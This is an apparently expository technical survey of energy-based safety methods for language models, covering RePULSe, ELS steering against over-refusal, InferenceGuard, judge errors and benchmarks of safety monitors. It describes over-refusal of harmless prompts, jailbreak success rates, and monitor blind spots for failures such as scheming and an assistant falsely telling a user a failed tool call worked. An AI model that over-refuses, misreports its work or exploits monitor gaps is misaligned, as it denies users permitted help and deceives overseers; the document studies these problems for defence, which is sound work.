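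Tan and Hong also consider a tuned model that repeatedly revises its own answer. Under strong assumptions, the process works like MCMC: the distribution of answers never moves further from a fixed long-run distribution that tends to favor better answers. One assumption is that the reward for a revision equals the quality of the new answer minus that of the old one. Another is that the model has reached the optimum of its training objective, which the experiments above give little reason to expect.

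### RePULSe

A one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times in a billion requests. Reinforcement learning has trouble removing such failures because it directly lowers a response's probability only after sampling it, and a well-trained model hardly ever samples its worst responses. In October 2025, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduced RePULSe, a method that deliberately searches for those responses.

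It defines a second target distribution, proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(+βE(x, y))

Reversing the sign of an energy makes the distribution favor harmful text. The formula uses the current model π instead of the original one, so the search concentrates on the failures that remain. Suppose unsafe answers have an energy of 5. If the model gives them 2% of the time, they make up 75% of the second target at β = 1. If the model gives them once in a million answers, their share reaches 77% at β = 3.

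Since the model itself rarely produces such samples, RePULSe trains another language model, the proposal, to find them. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample responses from the proposal, and weight each by the ratio of its probability under the second target to its probability under the proposal.
2. Train the proposal toward the second target.
3. Sample responses from the main model, and compute an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
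4. Apply that update together with a term that lowers the main model's log-probability for the weighted samples from part 1.

The proposal is trained with a mass-covering objective, because a proposal that samples only one kind of failure would leave the others uncorrected. The training method adapts the contrastive method for learning twist functions. DPG matched this method in a toy test but did worse in larger ones. When all the samples for a prompt are identical, DPG makes that response even more likely, which can start a feedback loop, while the contrastive update cancels to zero.

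The toy test used DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, with one prompt and responses of at most two tokens. A response was bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. With so few possible responses, the researchers could calculate the probability of a bad one exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but little after that. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward. Without a KL penalty, the trained model often gave meaningless answers such as "member member", so a low rate of bad outputs didn't mean the answers were good.

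In the larger experiments, the researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model to write up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model to write up to 100, using 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. A response counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a strict threshold. The researchers compared methods by their share of bad responses and by their average reward minus the KL penalty. The second measure shows how close a model is to the KL-regularized target. A soft target gives some probability to bad text, so a model that has reached it can only reduce bad outputs further by moving away from it.

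RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the two measures than standard reinforcement learning, though for the smaller model only at low rates of bad output. It also beat methods that penalized bad responses more heavily but didn't train a proposal to find them. This suggests that a stronger penalty is of limited use if training rarely samples bad responses.

RePULSe samples from two models, which roughly doubles the computation per step. For a fair comparison, every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model only half as often. With equal numbers of updates, its advantage was larger. But with a weaker KL penalty, when training took longer to converge, RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that had twice as many updates.

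The same reward model guided the training and judged the results, so the evaluation could not detect harmful responses that the reward model scores too well. The test of the larger model also used only 50,000 responses per method, across five training runs. Even if none had been bad, the true rate of bad responses could have been as high as about 6 in 100,000, so the test provides little evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

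The researchers also tested ten held-out prompts with an automated attack that adds text to a prompt to provoke a bad response. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but with ten prompts, each success changes the rate in a run by ten percentage points.

The method may also have difficulty with models that are already quite safe, since the proposal then has few failures to learn from. Training also makes the proposal produce harmful text, and the paper warns that a capable proposal could cause significant harm if someone stole or leaked it.

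### When to decode and when to fine-tune

Fine-tuning makes more sense as the number of requests grows. In the smaller RePULSe experiment, each method generated about 400,000 responses during training. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per request, so it would pass that total after about 27,000 requests. Parameter updates and trial runs raise the break-even point, but a busy chatbot would still reach it soon. But if the base model already complies 98% of the time, rejection sampling rarely needs a second draw, and fine-tuning saves little beyond the computation for scoring and the wait for a complete response.

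Decoding is better than fine-tuning for rules that change often, because a developer can add an energy, remove one or change its strength without retraining. After a medicine recall, for example, the decoder only needs a scorer with the new list. A fine-tuned model needs to be trained and tested again, and switching to a new base model means repeating the fine-tuning.

The developer's access to the model can also determine which methods are available. Reinforcement learning and DPG need the model's weights, while decoders that only choose among finished responses don't. Without the weights, the developer can still use distillation if the model's provider offers supervised fine-tuning, by choosing good responses with a decoder and submitting them as training examples.

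Fine-tuning also removes the separate score. A decoder assigns each response an energy, which the developer can record, compare with a threshold, or use to tell a scoring failure from a sampling failure. In theory, a perfectly fine-tuned model still contains this information, since

log p0(y | x) − log π(y | x) = βE(x, y) + log Z(x)

In practice, the left-hand side reflects what the model learned, including its mistakes, and computing it requires probabilities from both models. It is simpler to score the fine-tuned model's responses with the original energy function.

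A developer can also combine fine-tuning with sampling at decoding time, as Eikema and colleagues did when they used a fine-tuned model as the proposal for quasi-rejection sampling. But if the energy function wrongly gives some harmful responses a low energy, the rejection step can't catch them, and training on the same energy function may have made them more common.

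## How well learned energies capture safety constraints

A decoder or fine-tuned model can match its target distribution closely and still produce harmful text, because the energy that defines the target may be wrong. Testing a safety energy takes at least four measurements: how much harmful text still gets through, how often the constraint degrades harmless answers, how much general ability the model loses, and whether the results hold up under a judge not used to train the energy.

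### Harmful answers that the energy misses

On the prompt with 2% unsafe answers, missing one unsafe answer in ten raised the final unsafe share from 0.014% to 0.22%. To see why more strength barely helps, let u be the base model's unsafe share and m the fraction of unsafe answers that get an energy of 0. As the strength grows, the recognized unsafe answers disappear, leaving the safe answers (1 − u) and the missed ones (um). The unsafe share therefore can't fall below

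um / (1 − u + um)

The table compares this prompt with the one on which 99% of answers are unsafe.

| Base model's unsafe share | Perfect energy, 5 nats | One in ten missed, 5 nats | One in ten missed, unlimited strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.014% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 99% | 40% | 91.3% | 90.8% |

A miss rate that looks tolerable on the first prompt makes the constraint nearly useless on the second, where missed unsafe answers outnumber safe ones by about ten to one. Even with the constraint applied at unlimited strength, the energy function would have to miss fewer than one unsafe answer in 148 to bring the unsafe share below 40%. An average miss rate across many prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well the constraint works on prompts where the base model usually gives unsafe answers.

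Scoring the outputs with the same energy function understates how many are unsafe. On the first prompt, it would flag only 0.012% of them, while the true unsafe share is about 17 times as high. To find the rest, someone has to read answers that the energy function accepted. At a rate of 0.22%, they would have to read about 1,400 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe answer.

### Harmless answers and fallible judges

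A scorer can catch nearly all harmful text by being too strict, and a test with only harmful prompts would not show this. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that filters based on Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, came close to a perfect score on adversarial prompts but raised refusals to about 34.5% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that decoders often change answers that would have been safe anyway, which can make those answers less helpful or fluent. False refusals are the easiest of these changes to count, although partial refusals complicate the count. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses a language model to sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and counts a partial refusal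 as half.

The judge should be a different model from the one that supplied the energy. Lin and Zhang, for example, guided their decoder with a reward model but measured safety with Llama Guard 3, which looks for 14 categories of harm. Such judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The best, JADES, agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless responses. At the higher of those error rates, a judge would flag 5.8% of outputs even if none were harmful. It may make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on these difficult ones, but it still can't measure a rate of 0.22% unless people check what it flags.

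### Early evidence from detoxification

The first large tests of learned safety scorers came from detoxification, which tried to stop GPT-2-era models from producing insults, slurs and threats. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering its activations with PPLM, and filtering its outputs. The filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none qualified, it returned the lowest-scoring one, so it combined rejection sampling with best-of-N. The paper measured the results with a different classifier, Perspective API, which was trained on online comments.

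By this measure, the methods greatly reduced toxicity. On nontoxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 44% to 5% with the filter, and to 1% with all three methods together. On toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 31% with the filter, and to 8% with all three.

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after strong detoxification, they found most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored as likely toxic to be harmless. Part of the reason is that false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's flags as unsafe answers become rarer. If a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, 65% of its flags are correct when 2% of answers are unsafe, but only 17% are correct when 0.22% are unsafe. Further reductions in the score can then look like progress even if readers would notice no difference.

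The false alarms also followed a pattern. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored as toxic contained the word "gay". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces this kind of error to the training labels. Annotators often mislabel African-American English as toxic because they don't know the dialect, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect, or the mere mention of a minority, as a sign of toxicity.

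In their experiments on GPT-2, steering the model with such a classifier through PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering widened the gap. With GeDi, which combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data, perplexity on African-American English went from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times.

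Detoxification also reduced general ability. Welbl and colleagues found that the strictest filtering of training data left the model with about the same loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The same filtering lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Perplexity and loss can fail to show that a constraint suppresses a topic, however. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for output filters that carries over to energies. Suppose βE(x, y) always lies between 0 and B nats. Then exp(−βE) is at least exp(−B) and Z(x) is at most 1, so

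q(y | x) ≥ p0(y | x) × exp(−B)

The loss on a text of n tokens can therefore rise by at most B/n nats per token. An energy that wrongly assigned 5 nats to every text about women could make such texts almost 148 times rarer. Yet the loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by at most 0.05 nats per token, or about 5% in perplexity. Counting how often each topic and dialect appears in generated text is more informative than the loss.

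Later detoxification work, such as *UniDetox* (2025), used larger models with about 7 billion parameters. For chatbots, the main concerns are now dangerous assistance and unnecessary refusals, which depend on the user's request as well as the answer's wording.

### Energy Landscape Steering

Energy Landscape Steering (ELS) tries to reduce unnecessary refusals without making a chatbot more willing to help with harmful requests. Jiang, Ou and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026 in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, after an earlier version in *Energy-Driven Steering* (2025). The energy scores the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes at each token, rather than text.

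1. Give the base model 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from a medical safety dataset, and record its activations as it answers.
2. Label an answer good if it helps with a harmless request or refuses a harmful one, and bad if it does the reverse. Its activations get the same label.
3. For each layer, train a small network to give low energy to good activations and high energy to bad ones. The loss is InfoNCE, the ranking loss described earlier.
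4. Choose the layers whose networks separate the two groups best on held-out data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this means 15 layers.
5. At every token, change the activations h in those layers by gradient descent: h ← h − η × (gradient of E at h). The model continues from the changed activations, and its weights stay the same.

The text of the paper describes one gradient step per token, but its list of settings gives three for Llama-3.1-8B and twelve for Llama-2-7B.

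The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with before and after steering. Higher is better on harmless prompts, and lower is better on harmful ones. The last row gives accuracy on a general knowledge test.

| Test | Size | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORB-H (harmless, from OR-Bench) | 264 | 57.3 → 82.6 | 14.8 → 78.4 | 75.0 → 80.6 |
| XSTest (harmless) | 250 | 85.2 → 97.6 | 13.6 → 72.0 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
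| JBB (harmful) | 100 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 12.0 → 11.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 512 | 10.7 → 9.4 | 1.6 → 2.5 | 28.3 → 23.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 285 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 47.6 → 47.6 | 72.8 → 72.8 |

The gains on harmless prompts are large for both Llama models, which already refused a lot. Safety fell only for Llama-2 on HarmBench, where harmful compliance rose from about 8 prompts to 13. That increase could be chance, and four competing steering methods raised harmful compliance more, to between 5.3% and 7.8%. A cautious system prompt lowered Llama-3.1's harmful compliance on HarmBench to 2.3%, but it also lowered compliance on ORB-H to 41.0%.

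On the harmless prompts in ORB-H, ELS did only slightly better than its best competitor, AdaSteer, which brought Llama-3.1 to 81.1%, about four prompts fewer than ELS. The difference is clearer on the other measures, because AdaSteer raised harmful compliance on HarmBench to 13.5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points.

Jiang and colleagues also compared ELS with fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the self-play method, one model writes attacks while another learns to resist them. The four attack columns show success rates in percent, so lower is better.

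| Method | WGTest | HarmBench | WJB | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 22.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 53.3 | 94.0 | 68.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 | 46.8 | 94.0 | 63.4 |
| Self-play plus supervised fine-tuning | 13.8 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 39.6 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| ELS | 21.9 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 68.0 |

Fine-tuning was better on two of the attack sets and ELS on the other two, though the difference on DAN is only about two prompts out of 78. ELS hardly changed the result on WGTest. The clearest advantage of ELS is that it preserved MMLU accuracy, while every fine-tuned version lost 4 to 6 points. The unmodified model's score on harmless prompts differs from its XSTest score in the earlier table (94.0% against 85.2%), so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

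In a test of multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1, ELS reduced the success rate from 76% to 32%. The test covered only 50 harmful goals, so successes fell from 38 to 16. The other methods all reduced the rate to between 38% and 42%. One of them, Surgical, removes a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. Oddly, it halved the success of these attacks even though it had made the model comply with more harmful requests in the single-turn tests. Perhaps any change to the model disrupts attacks that weren't designed for the changed version. The test measured how well existing attacks transfer, so attackers who adapt to ELS might do better.

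ELS increased the average time per prompt on HarmBench from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds, about 3%. Most responses there are refusals, which tend to be short, so the increase may be different for long answers.

### Labels from refusal phrases

Jiang and colleagues decided whether an answer was a refusal by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". They used this method to label the training data and to compute compliance rates, so the same classification errors affect both the energy function and the main tests.

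They say they followed the methodology of JailbreakBench. But *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared several judges of jailbreak success with expert labels and rejected phrase matching as ineffective. Phrase matching agreed with the experts only 56.0% of the time, against 87.7% for Llama Guard 2. The 56.0% may not carry over to harmless prompts, where telling an answer from a refusal is usually easier.

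*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a phrase matcher for detecting refusals on 160 responses from models steered at eight strengths. The matcher rarely mistook an answer for a refusal, but it missed refusals that used different wording, such as a response that only objected that the request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype". At the two highest strengths, the matcher's agreement with an independent judge fell to 60% and 50%. Steering had reduced the text to repetitive nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase.

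On harmless prompts, these errors would exaggerate the benefit of ELS, because a politely reworded refusal counts as compliance. On harmful prompts, they can exaggerate or understate the benefit, because a reworded refusal counts as harmful compliance, while dangerous instructions that begin with "I'm sorry, but" count as a refusal.

The ELS results probably don't come from broken text, since accuracy on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. In one printed example, the unmodified Llama-3.1 refuses to explain how to whittle a wooden knife, while the steered model gives useful instructions. ELS also raised the model's score for recognizing unsafe content from 6.4 to 8.2 out of 10 on 60 multi-turn dialogues, as judged by GPT-4o mini. At least some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but a judge that reads the whole answer would have to rescore the ORB-H responses to determine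 how much of the 25-point gain is real.

The training labels have other problems. The paper's example of a harmless training prompt asks how to break into a network and distribute patients' private records, so refusing it is labeled "bad". The paper's pseudocode also treats every refusal as bad, even when the request is harmful, which contradicts its equations. The results fit the equations better, because an energy that penalized all refusals should have made the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

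Harmful compliance may also be too rare in the training data. If Llama-2 complied with harmful training prompts as rarely as it did with HarmBench prompts, only about 16 of the 1,000 would produce this failure. The energy function would then learn mostly from false refusals.

### An energy-based model or a classifier?

The energy in ELS depends on the activations at one layer and one token, not on a complete response, and the method doesn't multiply the base model's probability of a response by exp(−βE). ELS therefore doesn't define an energy-based model over text in the sense used so far.

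The training loss shows what the network learns instead. Write p_good(h) and p_bad(h) for the distributions of good and bad activations, and τ for the temperature in the loss, here 0.1. When good examples compete against bad ones under InfoNCE, the best energy is

E(h) = τ × log( p_bad(h) / p_good(h) ) + constant

This is the log-odds of a classifier that separates bad activations from good ones, multiplied by 0.1. Jiang and colleagues say that training effectively creates a classifier.

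They also interpret exp(−E(h)/τ)/Z as the probability density of good activations. But by the formula above, exp(−E/τ) is proportional to the ratio p_good/p_bad, which has to be multiplied by p_bad to give that density. The network also normalizes its intermediate values, which keeps the energy within fixed bounds. As a result, Z, the integral of exp(−E/τ) over all possible vectors, is infinite, and the density doesn't exist. This doesn't stop the method from working, because the gradient of the energy doesn't depend on Z.

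Unlike a penalty in nats, the step size η in ELS doesn't fix how much less likely an unsafe answer becomes. A developer has to find a good value by trial, as the ELS paper did separately for each model (0.1 for Llama-3.1 and 0.95 for Llama-2). ELS also doesn't limit the KL divergence from the base model, whereas PPLM, which also takes gradient steps using a classifier of activations, includes a term meant to limit it.

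ELS is closer to methods that predict the outcome from a prefix. Its classifier takes activations that summarize the prompt and the text so far. If it is trained on activations from every token, it estimates how likely the base model is to finish with a good answer, which is the lookahead term for a hard constraint, expressed as log-odds. The main text says the training data include every token, but the appendix says the researchers used only the last one. If the appendix is right, the classifier was trained on finished answers and then used to score unfinished ones, which worked poorly for reward models.

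The paper's theory covers only the learned energy. It shows that a small enough gradient step lowers the energy, but its argument that repeated steps lead to good behavior assumes that every local minimum of the energy is good. *Topological Steering* (2026), which studies a related technique, warns against treating improvements in activation space as universal safety guarantees and recommends using several judges. *BarrierSteer* calls its activation scorers classifiers, which is also the more accurate name for the learned energy here.

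### InferenceGuard

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) claims a much stronger guarantee for its method, InferenceGuard, which is that responses are safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. InferenceGuard combines a learned reward model, which measures how helpful a response is, with a learned cost model, which measures how harmful it is and serves as a safety energy. Each response starts with a safety budget of 10, which shrinks as costs accumulate.

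A third network, the critic, has about 0.7 billion parameters and reads the base model's internal state. It learns from the base model's own responses to predict whether a partial response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be in the end. The decoder then searches as follows:

1. Generate 128 continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. Give a large penalty to any continuation that the critic expects to exceed the budget, and score the others by their predicted helpfulness.
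3. If none looks safe, generate a second batch, without the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions.
4. Keep the best quarter of the continuations, extend them, and repeat until the responses are complete. Return the best one.

The critic is optional, because the decoder can also apply the cost model directly to partial responses.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which had some. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard safety dataset. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of responses within the budget, and "reward" is the average helpfulness score. The best-of-N row uses the same budget, with 500 samples for Alpaca and 200 for Beaver.

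| Method | Alpaca: safe | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: safe | Reward | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| ARGS with the cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

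As a search method, InferenceGuard found more responses within the budget than best-of-N and took less time, although it was still 33 to 65 times slower than the base model. The critic itself added only three percentage points for Alpaca.

The ARGS row shows why the safety column is not enough on its own. When a user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, ARGS with the cost model produced a rambling, ungrammatical sentence with no meaningful content. The cost model rates such text as harmless, which is partly right, but the text's reward is close to zero.

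### What "almost surely" covers

The proof of the guarantee assigns an infinite task cost to every response that uses up its safety budget. Any positive probability of such a response would make a decoding policy's average cost infinite. An optimal policy with finite average cost therefore stays within the budget with probability one.

The theorem assumes that a policy with finite cost exists and that the decoder finds the optimal one. The real decoder searches a limited number of continuations with an imperfect critic, and it uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one. If the second batch also fails, the decoder continues with the candidates it has. In the experiments, 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so that a response can't regain budget it has used, but many average costs in the experiments are negative,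 including −2.94 for Beaver with InferenceGuard.

Beaver's 100% doesn't establish a probability of one either. Even if none of the 3,400 test prompts produces a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.09%.

"Safe" here means that the learned cost stays within the budget. The same cost model supplied the critic's training labels, guided the search and scored the results, so the evaluation can't detect that model's errors. The guarantee would hold even if the cost model measured the wrong thing.

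Suppose the cost model misses one harmful answer in ten and never flags a harmless one. It flags 70.5% of Alpaca's ordinary answers, so about 78% would actually be harmful, including 7.8% that pass. Only 29.5% of all answers pass, so a decoder that sampled only from those would score 100% on this test even though about 27% of its answers would be harmful. Under the same assumption, 3.5% of Beaver's passing answers would be harmful. The actual miss rate is unknown, and InferenceGuard's search for helpful answers could make the harmful share higher or lower than plain sampling would.

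*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps only the average cost below a threshold, rather than constraining every response. It searches for the smallest penalty that achieves this, because a larger one would reduce helpfulness unnecessarily. Its cost model was trained on human judgments of which of two responses is more harmful, so the threshold limits only a predicted cost. To measure the remaining harm, a developer would need people, or at least an independent judge, to examine the responses the cost model accepts.

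## Failure on unfamiliar text and under heavy optimization

An energy function that passes its tests can still fail in use, because the text it scores may differ from its training text. Users cause part of this distribution shift by bringing new prompts, topics and languages. The decoder adds to it by searching for low-energy responses, including some whose energy is wrongly low. As optimization gets stronger, these errors make up a growing share of the responses it returns. Testing on more varied prompts helps with the shift caused by users but does little about the decoder's search, which can find such errors even on familiar prompts.

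### Where training leaves the energy free

In noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a response affects the loss in proportion to how often it appears among the positives or negatives. Suppose an odd kind of text makes up one in a billion of the positives and one in a billion of the negatives. Its correct energy is 0, but giving it −20 would add less than 0.00000002 nats to the average loss. Training won't correct an error that small, so the energy of such text depends on how the network generalizes from other text.

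*How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) and *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (2019) recommend choosing negatives close to the positives. This makes the energy more accurate on ordinary responses, but it gives the network no information about text that resembles neither the positives nor the negatives.

A residual EBM is partly protected because it multiplies the energy's factor by the base model's probability, which is tiny for most strange text. A low enough energy can still outweigh that probability. If the odd text above has an energy of −20 and everything else has 0, it makes up a third of the target distribution at β = 1. A decoder that draws 1,000 responses will almost never produce it, but one that follows the energy's gradient might move directly toward it.

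The base model's probability doesn't help on a new prompt. For example, a multilingual base model answers a Swahili question in fluent Swahili and gives that answer a high probability, even if the energy function was never trained on Swahili.

### Early tests on new generators and topics

In 2020, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* measured how well learned energies carry over to text from other sources. The energies came from networks trained to distinguish human from machine writing. Each test set was half human and half machine text, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

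Accuracy fell moderately when the machine text came from a model not used in training. An energy function trained to distinguish Wikipedia articles from a convolutional network's output had 92.9% accuracy on that network's text but 81.2% on a transformer's. When trained on the transformer's output instead, it had 87.9% accuracy on the transformer's text and 86.5% on the convolutional network's. The transformer's text was harder to detect, and training on it produced the energy function that generalized better.

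Changing the topic did more damage, as the table shows (accuracy in percent).

| Trained on | Books | News | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| News | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| All three | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.9 |

Training on all three collections worked well on all three, but this doesn't test performance on unfamiliar topics. When one collection was held out for testing, training on the other two raised the score by at most 2.8 points over training on the better of the two alone.

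The hardest test used web text written by GPT-2, and the training data included no web text. A larger network trained on all three collections had 79% to 93% accuracy when GPT-2 sampled only from its most likely tokens, but 55% to 66% when it sampled without that restriction. Further training on web text from the smallest GPT-2 raised accuracy above 90% even on text from the largest, so the topic of the training text mattered more than which model wrote it.

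The same energy functions also assigned lower energy to blocks of random tokens than to real text. According to the paper, the networks had learned to recognize machine text rather than human text, so they classified anything unlike the base model's output as human. Replacing a word or swapping two adjacent words in a human text also lowered its energy.

Deliberate edits worked even better. Using the energy's gradient, the researchers changed five words in a machine-written biography, producing phrases such as "After Health with a degree in edited". The energy fell from 0.77 to 0, while perplexity under the base model rose from 21 to 117. If those perplexities were computed over the 40 generated tokens, the text's log-probability fell by about 69 nats. A residual EBM would almost never produce the edited text, but a decoder that searched only for low energy could.

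These networks and generators are old, and the networks separated human from machine text rather than safe from harmful text. A recent benchmark tests the latter task directly.

### Monitors on unfamiliar failures

It is hard to test a commercial safety classifier on unfamiliar failures, because its training data may already contain them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this by training their own classifiers, or guard models, on about 85,000 conversations that excluded certain failures. They then tested for seven of these:

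- jailbreaks
- false claims about missing or failed software tools
- tool use that the assistant hides from the user
- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant suspects a test and plans around it
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user

Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The benchmark combined the guard model with two measures of unfamiliarity, both closely related to energies. Perplexity is based on the average surprisal per token under a language model trained on safe conversations, which is that model's energy, −log p, divided by the length. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard model's internal activations on a conversation lie from the center of a multidimensional bell curve fitted to its activations on safe conversations. Half the squared distance is the bell curve's energy, up to a constant. Although the guard model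 learned from both safe and unsafe conversations, the bell curve is fitted only to safe ones. A high value on either measure therefore indicates that a conversation is unusual, but not necessarily harmful.

The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The last column covers safe conversations translated into Swahili, so its percentages should be low.

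| Monitor | Familiar failures | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Hidden tool use | Insecure code | Average, seven new failures | Safe Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model | 90.8 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Five guard models, highest score | 90.3 | 48.4 | 28.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1 | 61.1 | 45.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 10.9 |
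| Guard and Mahalanobis | 91.3 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 38.1 | 98.4 |
| Guard and both | 91.1 | 70.0 | 51.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 39.2 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages than those here for the first and last monitors, 38.8% and 45.7%, because their averages include the familiar failures. On the new failures alone, the guard model caught less than a third, and the best combination caught about two fifths.

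The failures with software tools show how this happens. In the training data, every tool call succeeded and every conversation was safe. In one test conversation, the call failed and the assistant told the user it had worked. The guard model passed more than 99% of that test set, including this conversation. Perplexity didn't help, because averaging over the whole conversation diluted the effect of the few unusual tokens.

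More varied training data helped only partly. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the new failures and tested them on the seventh. For hidden tool use and scheming, this worked much better than combining the flags from separate models, each trained on one extra failure, but it made little difference for most of the others. Increasing model size helped more consistently, though a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters that included a measure of unfamiliarity did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger without one.

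With the Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged nearly every safe conversation in the Swahili column. Including twenty safe Swahili examples in the distance's training data cut the share flagged to 7.6%, without reducing detection of the new failures. The guard model scored perfectly in this column, but the benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so a monitor that never flagged Swahili would score the same.

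A developer could add a measure of unfamiliarity to the decoder's energy, but the decoder would then avoid unusual answers whether or not they were harmful. It seems better to use the measure to send unfamiliar conversations to a reviewer, who can add the harmless ones to the training data.

### Energy as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

In research on unfamiliar inputs, "energy" often means something else. A classifier computes one number, f_k(x), for each class k, and the energy score is

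E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

where the sum covers all classes. A high value is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. Suppose a classifier's outputs for "safe" and "unsafe" are 5 and 1 on one prompt and −2 and −6 on another. Both prompts are 98.2% likely to be safe according to the classifier, because only the difference between the outputs matters for that. But their energy scores are −5.02 and 1.98, so the second looks less familiar.

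The energy score depends on the overall level of a classifier's outputs, which ordinary training does not constrain. With two outputs, adding 7 to both changes the score but not the probabilities or the loss. The score therefore detects unfamiliar inputs only if the network happens to produce smaller outputs for them. For a guard model with a single output, the score adds no information because it only restates that output.

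*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard model meant to adapt to new attacks, uses the Mahalanobis distance instead. Its test on 1,050 prompts from ten types of jailbreak includes the energy score as a baseline. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) checks completed responses by looking for changes in energy in a language model's hidden states. Like the measures in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, these scores can flag a possible problem, but they don't show which of two responses is safer.

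### How a search finds blind spots

Suppose the prompts are familiar and the energy function is almost always right, but on some prompt, 0.1% of the base model's responses are harmful and get the lowest energies. Best-of-N returns a harmful response whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. To compare this with overall quality, assign the harmful responses a quality of 0 and every other response a quality equal to its rank by energy among all responses, scaled from 0 for the highest energy to 1 for the lowest. The average quality of the returned response is then N/(N + 1) × 0.999^(N+1).

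| Draws | Harmful outputs | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

Suppose an energy function mistakenly gives a very low energy to one bad response in every 1,000 on average. It would look 99.9% accurate in a test on ordinary responses. But if a system draws 1,000 responses per request and returns the one with the lowest energy, most of its outputs would be these errors.

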